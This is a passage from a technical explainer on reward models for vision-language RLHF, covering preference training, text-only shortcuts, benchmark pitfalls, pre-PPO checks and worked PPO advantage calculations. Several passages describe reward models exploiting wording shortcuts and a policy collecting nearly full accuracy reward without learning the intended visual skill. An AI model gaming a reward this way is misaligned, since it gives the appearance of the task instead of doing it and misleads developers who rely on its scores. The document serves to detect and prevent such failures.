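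Training for too long makes the scores overconfident. Most comparisons have only one label, so a model that sees the same pair repeatedly can memorise the winner and keep widening the gap between the two answers' scores. Increasing the gap from 3 to 6 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.049 to 0.002, even if one person in five would have chosen the other answer. Sun and colleagues therefore made only one pass, or epoch, through their data, as Ouyang and colleagues did for text. Yang and colleagues made three passes through 436,000 examples, using LoRA and a frozen image encoder.

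Sun and colleagues used their 500 validation comparisons to decide when to stop training, so the 65% accuracy they report on the same comparisons may be slightly too high.

### Adding text-only preferences

Text-only comparisons are much easier to find than comparisons about images, and Zang and colleagues included several text-only sets on instruction following and safety. To test the value of such data, Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained separate reward models on individual datasets. A model trained on 63,000 text-only pairs correctly ranked 82.3% of the MM-RLHF test pairs, even though those pairs are about images and videos. A model trained on 2 million pairs from the multimodal dataset MMPR ranked 64.1% correctly.

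The models trained only on text did worse on hallucination, scoring between 58% and 63% on a benchmark category that tests for it, while those trained on MMPR and RLAIF-V scored 96% and 92%. Text data seems to help mainly with safety and mathematics, where a model can often judge an answer without much information from the image. The strong result on MM-RLHF may also mean that the better answer can often be identified from the wording alone.

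Adding image comparisons did not improve judgements of text-only answers, and text-only language models trained on the same text data did better at that task. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping two reward models and choosing between them based on whether the prompt contains an image.

### Other designs and their cost inside PPO

PPO calls the reward model many times during training. LLaVA-RLHF's training scored 512 answers in each of about 500 steps, roughly 256,000 in total. A reward model that returns only a score can process the image, question and answer in one forward pass, which is a single run through the network. A reward model that writes text needs another pass for every token it writes, and these passes must run one after another.

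| Design | Input | Output | Work for eight answers to one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | One answer | A number | 8 passes |
| Scores by dimension | One answer | Several scores, combined into one | 8 passes |
| Critique, then score | One answer | A written critique and a number | 8 critiques |
| Reasoning judge | Two answers | Written reasoning and a verdict | 56 judgements for every pair in both orders |
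| Joint scoring | All eight answers | A number for each | 1 longer pass |

#### Judges that write a verdict

A generative judge keeps the layer that predicts words. Its prompt contains the image, the question and two answers, and it replies with the number of the better one. Training uses the ordinary loss for predicting text, applied to the correct verdict $l$:

$$L = -\log \pi(l \mid I, x, y_1, y_2)$$

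If the judge writes only the verdict, one call takes little more compute than a scalar model's pass over both answers. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that a trained judge of this kind was about as accurate as a scalar model on one broad benchmark (71.2% versus 70.0%). Before training on preferences, the judge scored only 58.7%.

GRPO needs a reward for each answer, but a pairwise judge only compares two answers. To turn comparisons into rewards, Zhang, Yang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, compared every pair in both orders and added up each answer's results. That takes 8 × 7 = 56 judgements per question, or seven per answer, so scoring 256,000 answers would take about 1.8 million judgements.

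In another design, used in MM-RLHF, the reward model writes a critique of one answer, and a score head then turns the critique into a number. This design fits PPO better because it scores answers individually, but the model has to write a critique for each one. It also depends on good critiques. A version that Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's critiques did worse than the original, which was trained on human critiques.

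#### Judges that reason first

In *R1-Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to write out its reasoning before choosing the better response. They first fine-tuned it on 200,000 comparisons with reasoning written by GPT-4o. They then used reinforcement learning on the harder comparisons, where GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts or had failed three times, and rewarded the model when its choice matched the label.

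Because the reward depended only on the verdict, the judge model's reasoning sometimes supported one answer while its verdict favored the other. The team added a second model that checks whether the reasoning supports the verdict. This makes the two consistent, though both can still be wrong about the image.

Training was also unstable. If 255 judgements in a batch are right and one is wrong, the usual rescaling gives the wrong one a training signal of −15.96, large enough to disrupt the whole update. Zhang, Lu and colleagues discard signals outside the range −3 to 3. This keeps training stable, but in this case the judge learns nothing from its only mistake. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a badly misranked pair would have a strong but limited influence.

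The extra reasoning can improve accuracy. In a comparison by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, R1-Reward scored 85.7% in the hallucination category and their scalar model 78.4%, though the scalar model did better on general questions. Taking a majority vote over five samples improves R1-Reward further, but comparing eight answers would then require 280 judgements instead of 56. Even without voting, waiting for rewards took up much of the training time with R1-Reward, and the resulting policy scored lower on seven of nine measures than one trained with a scalar model.

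*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of image comparisons that such a judge needs. Reinforcement learning starts with 400,000 text-only comparisons, while the image encoder and projection layer stay frozen. It then uses comparisons in which captions replace the images, and finally comparisons with the images themselves. This raised accuracy on a standard benchmark from 66.6% to 75.9% without more image labels. However, the final judge writes a caption before reasoning, so every judgement takes longer. The judge also can't learn to check a detail, such as the position of the cat's paws, from a caption that leaves it out.

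#### Scores by dimension

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, avoid writing text but still give some explanation for a score. Their reward model, VL-MDR, scores an answer on 21 dimensions, such as object location, counting and common-sense reasoning. It uses the image and question to select the three most relevant dimensions and give them weights $\alpha_k$. The reward is

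$$R = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the answer's score on dimension $k$. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the scores after applying $\sigma$ are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The reward is then 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.83.

VL-MDR also replaces the Bradley-Terry loss. When one answer is better, the loss is $\max(0,\ 0.3 - (R_w - R_l))$, which falls to zero once the reward gap reaches 0.3 and so doesn't push the gap any wider. When the answers tie, the loss is the squared difference between their rewards, so VL-MDR can also train on ties, which other methods often discard.

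The whole calculation takes one forward pass, so VL-MDR takes little more compute than a scalar model inside PPO. If the reward rises during training, developers can see which dimensions account for the increase. However, the dimension labels come from three large vision-language models, which chose the relevant dimensions for each question. Chen, Huang and colleagues kept only the 321,000 of 414,000 pairs on which all three models agreed with the original preference. This filter removes many errors, but it may also remove cases where people noticed something the models missed.

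#### Scoring several answers in one pass

With a scalar model, scoring four answers to one question means processing the same image four times. Yang and colleagues put all the answers into one sequence, with a marker between them, and read a score from the last token of each. Training raises the probability of the best answer:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. If answer A scores 1.2, B scores 0.4, and C, the fluent but false paragraph about the motorcycle, scores 0.9, then the probability of A is 0.457 and the loss is 0.784.

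Scoring four answers jointly was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately for videos, and about twice as fast for images. The speedup is larger for videos because the visual input makes up most of the sequence.

Yang and colleagues also report that GRPO training with joint scoring raised the policy's win rate on WildVision, a benchmark based on users' questions, from 54.6% to 60.2%, while training with a scalar reward model raised it only to 55.8%. They attribute the larger gain to comparing the answers directly. But they ran this test with Molmo2-4B, on which the scalar model had trained poorly, averaging 54.0% on reward benchmarks against 64.8% for joint scoring. With Qwen3-VL-4B, the gap was only 2.1 points, and the scalar model was more accurate on all three benchmarks of image pairs. The weak scalar model may therefore explain part of the difference between the policies.

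Joint scoring suits GRPO, which already samples several answers to each question. PPO can work with one answer per question, in which case joint scoring saves no image processing. With joint scoring, the reward is also no longer a function $r(I,x,y)$ of the image, question and answer alone. An answer's score can also depend on the answers before it in the sequence, but not on those after it. Yang and colleagues shuffle the answers during training to reduce this effect, but the same answer can still earn different rewards in different groups.

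## Testing the reward model before using it

A reward model can predict people's choices well by using a text-only shortcut, a pattern in the wording that predicts the preference label without the image. Suppose that short, plain answers usually beat long, colourful ones in the training comparisons. A model that has learned only this rule will score answer A, that nobody is riding the motorcycle, above answer C, the long paragraph about a woman in a red helmet. It would rank them the same way if the photograph did show a woman in a red helmet. Held-out comparisons from the same dataset can't reveal the problem, because the shortcut works on them too.

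### Removing the image

The simplest test is to remove the image and see whether accuracy falls. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Devil Is in the Details* with three preference datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They built scalar reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, and kept the test images out of the training sets. The table gives the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly.

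| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| With images | Without images | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Models that never received an image were only 1.2 points less accurate on average than models that always did. Removing the images from models that had trained with them lowered their accuracy by 2.8 points.

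Removing images only at test time shows whether a finished model depends on them, while training without images shows whether the data require them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies this distinction to policies, replacing the images with plain grey ones. In one run, the training prompts also included a caption from which the policy could read the answer. The policy earned almost the full accuracy reward but did not learn the visual skill that the task was meant to teach.

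A small drop does not prove that a reward model ignores the image, because removing either the image or the wording changes little when both point to the same answer. Li, Wen and colleagues therefore tested each model on the other two datasets, where the wording follows different patterns.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
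| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

The reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset each had trained on and 68.1% on the others. The POVID model scored 100% on its own test set but did worse than chance on RLHF-V. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions averaged 78.8% on the other two datasets, and one trained on all 79,000 averaged 79.3%.

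To see how closely these failures follow the shortcut, the team trained a text-only model on each dataset and had it rank the test pairs from the other datasets. The ordinary reward model, which also saw the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on those it got right, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points. Some gap would appear without any shortcut, since certain comparisons are hard for every model, but a gap this large suggests that the wording often outweighed the image.

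### Where the shortcuts come from

The way a dataset is made can leave patterns in its text. The errors inserted into POVID's rejected answers often add descriptive detail that the question did not ask for. Models trained on POVID learned to give lower scores to answers with such detail, whether or not it was true. When Li, Wen and colleagues slightly reworded both answers to one question, neither the ordinary model nor the text-only one gave the correct answer the higher score.

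Length is another clue to which answer is preferred. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. Favouring shorter answers therefore helps on POVID and hurts on RLHF-V, which may partly explain the POVID model's 47.8%. The text-only models also used other clues, since they lost little accuracy on test sets in which the preferred answer was longer exactly half the time.

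*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes a score head trained to prefer captions written by people over a model's captions for the same images. On a public benchmark where models had written both answers in each pair, it ranked only 36% of the pairs correctly. When it chose among 16 captions of a photograph, its choices contained invented objects more often than random choices did. It had apparently learned the shortcut of recognising human writing, which does not show whether a caption is true.

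Wording is also easier to learn from than an image. A network can detect a telltale phrase directly, but to check a claim it has to find the relevant part of the picture among hundreds of vectors. Once the wording reliably predicts the label, the Bradley-Terry gradient is close to zero, so further training does little to make the model use the image. Li, Wen and colleagues gave the model more visual detail by letting it divide each image into more pieces. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose, but going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut.

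### Shortcut-aware training

Their remedy gives more weight to comparisons that the wording does not settle. A text-only model trains alongside the reward model on the same pairs. If $L$ is the reward model's loss on a pair and $L_t$ is the text-only model's loss, the pair's weight and its new loss are

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = w \cdot L$$

Training treats $w$ as a fixed number, so the reward model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight.

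In the comparison between answers A and C, A is the preferred answer. If the text-only model scores C, the long paragraph, 0.8 higher than A, its loss is 1.171. If the reward model, which receives the photograph as input, scores A 0.8 higher than C, its loss is 0.371. The weight is then 1.171 / (0.371 + 1.171) = 0.76.

Suppose instead that the wording had revealed the answer, and the text-only model had scored A higher by 3 points. Its loss would be 0.049 and the weight only 0.12. The first version of the pair changes the reward model more than six times as strongly as the second.

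The weight depends on the ratio of the losses, not on their size. If both models have the same loss on a pair, its weight is 0.5, whether that loss is low or high, perhaps because the label is wrong. The method therefore favours pairs where the image seems to help, rather than all difficult pairs.

Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset's test set fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The smaller 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of InternVL2 gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar datasets. The text-only model roughly doubles the work of training, but developers can discard it afterwards, so scoring answers during PPO takes no more work than before.

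Li, Wen and colleagues also tested whether the new reward models choose better answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, the reward model selected the highest-scoring one, and GPT-4o graded it. The questions came from MM-Vet, which tests a range of visual skills; LLaVA-Bench, which tests helpfulness; and MMHal-V, a version of MMHal-Bench in which the grader also receives the image.

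| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, shortcut-aware | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, shortcut-aware | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, shortcut-aware | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Shortcut-aware training improved all nine results, though some only slightly. In three of the nine cases, the answers picked by the standard reward models scored lower than the answers InternVL2-8B gave without any selection. Yet one of these reward models had ranked 87% of its own test pairs correctly, and another had ranked 100% correctly.

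### What the public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks let developers test a reward model on comparisons they did not collect. A typical item has an image, a question, two answers and a label for the better answer. A scalar reward model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. Judge models can favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so testers show them the pair in both orders or take a majority vote over runs with the order shuffled.

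Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) collected hard items for *VL-RewardBench*. For questions on hallucination and general topics, they kept only pairs that four small vision-language models had all misjudged, then had people check the labels. This selection explains why some open models scored far below 50%, and why Gemini models that scored 58% and 67% on the benchmark exceeded 95% on randomly chosen pairs. Because about 60% of the items concern hallucination, they recommend averaging the accuracies of the three categories.

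*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, February 2025) is a broader test set covering correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual questions. The best judges tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) devotes three of its four parts to generating or editing images and the fourth to reasoning about them. Each reasoning item pairs a correct answer, whose reasoning three annotators all found sound, with one that is either wrong or reaches the right result through bad reasoning. Some answers include sketches, and GPT-5 was strongly biased toward answers with images. It chose the better answer 88% of the time when that answer contained an image, but 39% of the time when only the worse one did.

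MM-RLHF's benchmark is the smallest, with 170 pairs. It also has a stricter score, which counts a question as correct only if the model ranks every pair of answers to it correctly. Chen, Huang and colleagues report that their reward model, VL-MDR, got 85.3% of the pairs right but 69.6% on the stricter score.

| Benchmark | Size | Leading published result |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 pairs | 82.2% (category average), Yang and colleagues' joint-scoring model |
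| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs | 82.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2, reasoning part | 1,000 pairs | 79.5%, Gemini 3 Pro |
| MM-RLHF's benchmark | 170 pairs | 92.9%, Zhang, Yang and colleagues' scalar model |

These results date from September 2025 to April 2026, so they leave out newer judge models. Progress has been fast. On VL-RewardBench, the highest category average was 62.5% in November 2024, and Zang and colleagues reached 70.0% two months later.

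Small leads mean little. Yang and colleagues' reward model scored 92.4% on MM-RLHF's benchmark, with one fewer correct pair than the leader. Testing procedures can change scores far more. Yang and colleagues report a category average of 66.7% on VL-RewardBench for Qwen2.5-VL-7B used as a judge, while Chen, Huang and colleagues report 36.9% for the same model. Differences in the prompt or in the handling of unclear verdicts may explain the gap. Scores are safest to compare when one team has tested all the models in the same way.

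Benchmarks can also overlap with training data. VL-RewardBench drew items from POVID, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, which developers also use to train reward models. The October 2026 paper on unsupervised reward modelling found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 released pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, compared with 60% to 64% for models that had not trained on them, but did no better than the other models on the remaining pairs.

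A single overall score can also hide a shortcut. In the same work, a reward model with 2 billion parameters scored 70.8% on Multimodal RewardBench and one with 8 billion scored 65.9%. The smaller model led because of the safety category, where it scored 99.8% and the larger one 18.7%. The researchers traced this gap to answer length, as related score heads tended to give higher scores to shorter answers at the smaller size and to longer ones at the larger size. Without the safety and visual-question categories, the larger model led 65.8% to 60.2%.

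### Does a higher rank make a more useful reward model?

The best evidence that a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicts its usefulness comes from selecting among finished answers. Li, Wei and colleagues had two policies write eight answers to each question in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level problems with images, and had six judge models pick one. The correlation between the judges' benchmark accuracy and the improvement they produced was 0.95 for one policy and 0.91 for the other. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 on four tasks with seven judges.

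These correlations come from a handful of judges that range from weak to very strong. A model that can solve a problem itself tends to do well both on the benchmark and as a selector, and MMMU-Pro also supplied some of VL-RewardBench's items. The results therefore support using a benchmark to reject a poor reward model, but they are weaker evidence for using one to choose between two good models.

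*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes reward models that learn to score real captions above altered copies. The researchers used CLIP to measure how much each change lowered the caption's match with the image, and divided the copies accordingly. They then trained one score head on changes that barely lowered the match and another on changes that lowered it a lot.

The two heads nearly tied on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second head led by 6.4 points on hallucination items (78.4% to 72.0%) but trailed by 6.6 points on reasoning items. A developer who looked only at the first benchmark would have no reason to prefer either head, even though the second is clearly better at judging hallucination.

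The researchers then trained a new head on the policy's own mistakes. They sampled 16 answers to each question and used programs to sort them into correct and incorrect, which gave 3,462 pairs. They checked captions with CHAIR, which compares the objects a caption mentions with the labelled objects in the photograph, and they report the share of captions that mention at least one absent object.

When the new head picked the best of 16 captions, this share fell by 5.1 points, from about 37% for the policy's ordinary captions to 32%. Captions picked by an 8-billion-parameter head trained on altered captions did slightly worse than the ordinary ones, at about 40%. A perfect selector would have lowered the share to about 8%.

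Yet the new head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the head it replaced. On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the new head scored 53.9% and the old one 53.3%, so the abstract slightly overstates the result when it says that scores fell on every reward benchmark. In a version with 4 billion parameters, continuing from the old head instead of starting from scratch raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by a point. Better selection can therefore accompany a lower benchmark score but doesn't require one.

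A head trained on altered captions can recognise an altered copy at least 93% of the time, but that does not help it find the most accurate of 16 captions the policy wrote itself. A plausible reason is that benchmark pairs mostly contain other models' answers or deliberately inserted errors. One weakness of the experiment is that CHAIR both supplied the training labels and measured the result. The gain shows that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects, but they could still contain more wrong colours or leave out more true details.

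Fewer experiments go on to train a policy, and their results conflict. Chen, Huang and colleagues used several reward models to label preference pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on those pairs without running a reward model during training. MM-RLHF's reward model averaged 51.0% on VL-RewardBench and VL-MDR averaged 71.8%, but the resulting policies scored almost the same on LLaVA-Bench (101.4 and 101.9, up from 90.3 before training).

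DPO can help even when the pairs are random. In the October 2026 work, one round of DPO on pairs chosen by a reward model lowered the share of captions that mention an absent object from 44.6% to 39.0%, while random pairs lowered it to 41.2%. Training on the reward model's pairs also made the captions 7% shorter, so the reward model's choices may account for less than the full 2.2-point difference.

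In Yang and colleagues' GRPO runs, by contrast, the reward model with the higher benchmark average raised the policy's LLaVA-Bench score from 92.4 to 97.0, while the other lowered it to 91.6. This is only one comparison, and the two reward models also differ in how they score answers. But GRPO is more like PPO than DPO is, because the policy keeps generating answers and learning from their scores. A faulty reward model can do more damage in that setting, since the policy can learn to produce the answers the reward model overrates.

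None of these experiments used PPO, so it is still unknown how well a reward model's benchmark rank predicts the outcome of a PPO run. Testing the reward model on the policy's own answers gives better evidence than a higher benchmark rank.

### Checks to run before PPO

The checks that take the least work come first, and a failure at any step is a reason to fix the reward model or its data before going on.

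1. **Measure accuracy on new images.** Keep every test image out of the training set, and have several people label some of the comparisons, so that the result can be set against the ceiling that their disagreement imposes.
2. **Replace the images with grey ones.** Accuracy should fall clearly on questions about objects, counts and colours. If it hardly moves, the wording may be doing most of the work.
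3. **Train a text-only model on the same comparisons.** Then measure the reward model's accuracy on the test pairs that the text-only model gets wrong. With 500 test pairs and a text-only accuracy of 75%, only 125 such pairs remain, and the result is uncertain by up to nine points either way, so this check needs a large test set.
4. **Check for a length bias.** Compare accuracy on pairs where the preferred answer is longer with accuracy on pairs where it is shorter. A large difference in either direction is a warning.
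5. **Test on data that someone else collected in a different way.** A public benchmark will do, once the developers have removed any overlap with their training data. They should read the scores by category and give most weight to the categories that match the planned use.
6. **Let the reward model choose among the policy's own answers.** Sample 16 to 64 answers to each of a few hundred new questions from the model that PPO will start from. Have people compare the top-scoring answer with a randomly chosen one, without telling them which is which. If the top-scoring answers are no more accurate, PPO has little to gain from this reward model.
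7. **Repeat the selection with pools of different sizes.** Choosing from 4, 16 and then 64 answers puts increasing pressure on the score. If people's ratings stop rising or start to fall while the score keeps climbing, the reward model is already favouring the wrong answers, and PPO is likely to make the problem worse.

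## Running PPO step by step

In each round of PPO, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable. Sun and colleagues ran about 500 rounds to train LLaVA-RLHF.

### One iteration

Each iteration needs images and questions but no example answers. Sun and colleagues used the 50,000 conversations they held back, plus 12,000 multiple-choice and 10,000 yes/no questions. They took only the first question of each conversation, because later questions follow answers that GPT-4 wrote and that may contain hallucinations. Zang and colleagues instead drew their questions from the reward model's training data, favouring general chat and instruction following. This keeps PPO on material the reward model has already trained on, but it makes a rising reward score weaker evidence of how well the model handles new images.

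```
policy    = copy of the fine-tuned model
reference = frozen copy of the fine-tuned model
value     = copy of the reward model, with one output per token

repeat about 500 times:
    sample a batch of images I and questions x

    for each (I, x):
        y     = answer sampled from the policy
        score = reward_model(I, x, y)
        for each token t of y:
            logp_old[t] = log-probability under the policy
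            logp_ref[t] = log-probability under the reference
            V[t]        = value(I, x, tokens before t)
            r[t]        = -beta * (logp_old[t] - logp_ref[t])
        r[last] = r[last] + score
        compute advantages A[t] and returns R[t] from r and V

    normalise the advantages over the whole batch

    for each group of answers in the batch, once or several times:
        logp_new = log-probabilities under the current policy
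        ratio    = exp(logp_new - logp_old)
        update the policy with the clipped objective
        update the value model towards the returns R
```

The loop compares the policy with two models. The KL penalty in the reward compares it with the reference model, so it reflects all the change since PPO began. Clipping uses the old policy that generated the current batch, and therefore accounts only for changes made since then.

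Both comparisons give a quick test for bugs. In the first iteration, the policy and the reference are identical, so every log-ratio between them should be zero. At the first gradient step of any iteration, every probability ratio between the current policy and the old policy should be one. If either test fails, the code may be resizing the image differently in two places, or computing log-probabilities at a different temperature from the one used for sampling.

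### From one score to an advantage for each token

Write $s_t$ for everything the policy has as input when it picks token $t$: the image, the question and the tokens before $t$. The reward for that token is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(I,x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each token gets a penalty if the policy now gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and a small bonus if the probability is lower. The reward model's score for the whole answer is added to the last token's reward.

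Suppose the policy answers the motorcycle question with "Nobody is riding it". We treat each word as one token and ignore the end-of-answer token. The log-ratios to the reference model are 0.2, −0.1, 0.5 and 0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reward model's score is 1.2. The log-ratio of 0.5 means that the policy is about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model to produce "riding", so the KL penalty for that token is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. With the score added to the last token, the four token rewards are −0.02, 0.01, −0.05 and 1.20.

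The return of a token is the total reward from that token to the end. For "riding", it is −0.05 + 1.20 = 1.15. To judge whether a return is good, PPO compares it with the value model's prediction $V(s_t)$, made before the token was chosen. Most implementations use generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$$

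The surprise $\delta_t$ is the reward for one token plus the change in the value model's prediction after that token. No reward follows the last token, so the next value there is zero. The advantage $A_t$ adds up the surprises from token $t$ onwards and gives later ones less weight. The discount $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less, and $\lambda$ controls how far back a surprise affects earlier tokens. When both are 1, as in LLaVA-RLHF, the advantage is the return minus the predicted value.

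| Token | Token reward | Return | Predicted value | Advantage, γ = λ = 1 | Advantage, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −0.02 | 1.14 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| is | 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| riding | −0.05 | 1.15 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| it | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All four advantages are positive because the answer scored higher than the value model predicted. "Riding" has a negative reward of its own, but the final score more than makes up for it.

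*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) explains the choice of $\lambda$ as a trade-off. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage estimate uses the rewards actually received, so it doesn't depend on the value model being right, but it varies with the random sampling of every later token. A lower $\lambda$ gives estimates that vary less but include more of the value model's errors.

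The last column uses Zang and colleagues' settings, which make little difference over four tokens. But their trained model's answers averaged 274 tokens on one benchmark. With $\gamma\lambda = 0.94$, a surprise at the end of an answer shrinks to about 0.2% of its size by the time it reaches a token 100 places earlier, so the policy learns the beginning of a long answer almost entirely from changes in the value model's predictions. The discount alone shrinks a score 273 tokens away to about 6% of its value, which makes a good score worth more in a shorter answer.

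Sun and colleagues then normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. The code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same. Normalising can change an advantage's sign. If the batch held only the four tokens above, the advantage of "Nobody" would become about 1.3 and that of "it" about −1.1, so training would make "it" less likely even though the answer was good. Over hundreds of answers, the average is more meaningful, and a token gets a positive advantage if it did better than the rest of the batch.

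### Updating the policy

Let $\rho_t$ be the current policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the old policy's. PPO maximises the average over all tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $\mathrm{clip}$ replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. If a token has a positive advantage, the update raises its probability, but only until it has gained a fraction $\epsilon$ over the old policy. Beyond that the formula offers no further gain. A token with a negative advantage likewise stops losing probability once it has lost that fraction.

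The token "riding" has an advantage of 0.15. If earlier updates on this batch have raised its probability by 30%, then $\rho = 1.3$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first term is 1.3 × 0.15 = 0.195 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.15 = 0.18. The formula takes the smaller value, 0.18, which does not change if the ratio rises further, so the gradient for this token is zero.

If the advantage were −0.15 at the same ratio, the unclipped and clipped terms would be −0.195 and −0.18. The unclipped term is smaller, so the gradient remains and pushes the probability back down. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only when it would push the ratio further outside the clipping range.

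| Ratio to the old policy | Advantage | Value used | Does the token still affect the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.18 (clipped) | No |
| 1.3 | −0.15 | −0.195 | Yes, its probability falls |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.105 | Yes, its probability rises |
| 0.7 | −0.15 | −0.12 (clipped) | No |

Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves, because updates from other tokens change the same weights and can push a clipped token's probability further. Many implementations therefore add a second safeguard. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes the usual one, which stops updates on a batch as soon as the average KL divergence from the old policy passes a set threshold.

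The formula printed in Zang and colleagues' paper divides by the reference model's probability, whereas standard PPO divides by the old policy's. This is probably a notation error. Taken literally, the formula would stop reinforcing any token whose probability had risen 20% since the start of training. Zheng and colleagues tried something close to this on a text model, always comparing against the reference model. It did less damage than they expected, and the run fluctuated only late in training. Combined with a KL penalty, the change made training steadier but the final model worse.

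### Updating the value model

The value model learns by reducing its squared error:

$$L_V = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V(s_t) - R_t\big)^2$$

where $R_t$ is the return. In words, each prediction moves towards the total reward that actually followed. For the four-token answer with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the errors are the advantages themselves, and the loss is 0.029. After the update, the value model will predict slightly more than 0.9 for this image and question, so the same answer will earn a smaller advantage next time.

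Some implementations clip this update too. The pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) computes a second error with the new prediction held within a fixed distance of the old one, and uses the larger of the two errors. It also makes the value model a small extra output on the policy instead of a separate network. That saves a lot of memory, but both losses update the same weights, so developers have to choose how much the value loss counts. The textbook's code multiplies it by 0.1.

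Sun et al. and Zang et al. both use a separate value model and initialize it from the reward model. The reward model was trained to score finished answers, while the value model has to predict the final score from a partial answer such as "Nobody is". This initialization still gives the value model some information about which answers score well, and probably about the offsets that make scores higher for some images than for others.

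Zheng and colleagues found, in experiments with 7-billion-parameter text models, that a value model started from the fine-tuned model ended up about as good as one started from the reward model, differing only in early stability. Training the value model alone before the first policy update helped more. They recommend this instead of the usual warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. The policy's starting point mattered far more than the value model's. Without supervised fine-tuning first, PPO badly damaged the policy's language.

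### One score for a whole answer

The reward model gives one score to an answer that may be almost entirely correct. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that when an 8-billion-parameter text model answered financial questions from supplied documents, 2.77% of the tokens in an average answer were hallucinated. Yet 94.7% of groups of eight answers to the same question included at least one answer with a hallucination. InstructBLIP's image descriptions had a much larger hallucinated share, but most of their text was still accurate.

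Suppose a 100-token description of the motorcycle contains three invented tokens, and the answer scores badly. Training then lowers the probability of many of the 97 correct tokens along with the three wrong ones. Over thousands of answers, these errors partly cancel out, because true phrases also occur in high-scoring answers, while the invented "red helmet" occurs mostly in low-scoring ones. But this requires many samples and a reward model that gives lower scores to answers that mention the helmet.

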